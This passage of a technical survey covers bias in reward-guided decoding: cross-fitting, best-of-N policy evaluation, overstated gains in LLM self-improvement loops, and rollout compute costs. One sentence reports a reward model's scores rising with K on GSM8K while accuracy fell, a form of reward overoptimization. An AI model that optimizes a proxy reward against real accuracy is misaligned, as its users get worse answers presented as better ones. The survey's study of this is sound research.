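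A table of $N+1$ numbers, computed once by linear programming, reaches that rate, but subtracting the formula for the leading bias does not, because the formula breaks down when $p$ is near $1/N$. The paper proves these results but reports no training experiments. Its exact limit depends on $\log p$ going to minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero. The soft value of a right-or-wrong reward stays finite at $p = 0$, so for a fixed $\beta$ its bias can in principle shrink faster, though it can't be zero for every $p$.

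Mohri and colleagues also examine splitting the responses into two groups and using the difference between them to reduce noise. This doesn't lower the leading variance, and an equal split makes the remaining bias about four times as large. Splitting doesn't help because which response falls in which half carries no information, so averaging over all possible splits is never worse than using any single split. This averaging reduced the mean squared error in the two-token table from 0.699 to 0.361.

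### Checking a selected output

Splitting helps more with reporting how good a choice is than with making the choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study experiments in which several treatments are compared and the one with the best average is deployed. They compare the reported value with both the value achieved and the best possible value, because the two comparisons may need different corrections. In the two-token example, the pooled program's reported value exceeds the value it achieves by 0.210 on average and the best possible value by 0.114.

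Cross-fitting uses one part of the data to choose a treatment and the other to measure it, then swaps the parts and averages the results. In simulations, it corrected the bias best when treatments were equally good or nearly so. When one treatment was clearly better, by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate was best. For differences in between, bootstrap methods, which estimate the bias by resampling the data, often had a low mean squared error. Berman and colleagues recommend using all the data to choose the treatment, however much the treatments differ.

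Cross-fitting estimates the value of choices made with only part of the data. In the two-token example, its estimate is $-0.164$, the value achieved with one score per token, but a program that pools both scores achieves $-0.096$. Evaluating the choices on a fresh set of outcomes avoids this mismatch. Berman and colleagues add that correcting the bias can raise the variance so much that a decision-maker can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing option.

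*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one true reward per prompt to evaluate best-of-K. If a share $u$ of the reference model's responses score lower than a stored response, best-of-K returns that response $Ku^{K-1}$ times as often as the reference model does (ignoring ties). Sampling from the reference model is enough to estimate $u$, without knowing any response's probability. A second model predicts the true reward of best-of-K's choices. The difference between actual and predicted rewards on the stored responses, weighted by that ratio, corrects the second model's errors.

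The weights grow quickly with K, and for K = 64 their mean square is about 32. If the reward predictions did not help, 1,000 stored responses would give an estimate about as precise as 31 responses chosen by best-of-64. Good predictions reduce this loss of precision, since only the prediction errors get the large weights.

Schweisthal and colleagues also propose a cautious way to choose K: compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement for every K at once, use the K with the highest bound, and don't steer if no bound is positive. On GSM8K, they found that a reward model's scores kept rising with K while accuracy peaked and then fell.

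### Measured gains in self-improvement loops

Some systems repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a change if it scores better on a small test set. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measure how much those scores overstate accuracy. In each round, Qwen models wrote four new versions of their instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on the same set of test questions, which was reused throughout. After the loop, the score on these questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

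The selection formula, which assumes normally distributed quality and errors, predicts the size of the effect well on average. Hu and Tang adapt it to candidates that share errors and count only accepted changes. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the measured gains were too high by 9.1 points on average, and the adapted formula predicted 9.0. In individual settings, the prediction was off by several points.

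Later rounds showed less overstatement than the model predicts for fresh questions. If the current version scored high by luck, each challenger has to beat an inflated score. This can block harmful changes, but also real improvements.

One rule split the test set, choosing the best rewrite on half the questions and accepting it only if it also won on the other half. Over complete runs, it did no better than accepting every measured improvement. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

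### What a second set costs in computing

Splitting existing rollouts costs nothing extra to compute, but a new independent set can be expensive. Suppose a program steers a response of $T$ tokens, compares $K$ candidates at every token, and finishes $N$ rollouts after each. The average rollout runs for half the response, so the program generates about

$$\frac{KNT^2}{2}$$

tokens. With $T=1{,}000$, $K=10$ and $N=8$, that is 40 million tokens for one response, and a second set of rollouts adds another 40 million.

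A second reward model could score the existing 80,000 rollouts instead. Reading them would take less time than generating them, because a model can process many tokens of finished text at once.

Trained value networks need much less computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to model size, so a 1-billion-parameter network that evaluates ten candidates per position adds about 14% to the computation of running a 70-billion-parameter model, and a second network adds another 14%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, each network would add 125%. Networks that value all possible next tokens in one pass reduce these figures by a factor of ten. Using two output heads on one network adds almost no computation, but the heads share many of their errors.

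Steering less often reduces computation far more than any choice of estimator. Ji and colleagues allow responses of up to 3,072 tokens and steer in blocks of 192. With eight candidates and eight full-length rollouts for each, steering at every token would require generating about 300 million tokens, compared with about 1.7 million for steering once per block. They also cut rollouts short, and their method averaged 0.22 minutes per problem on MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter model.
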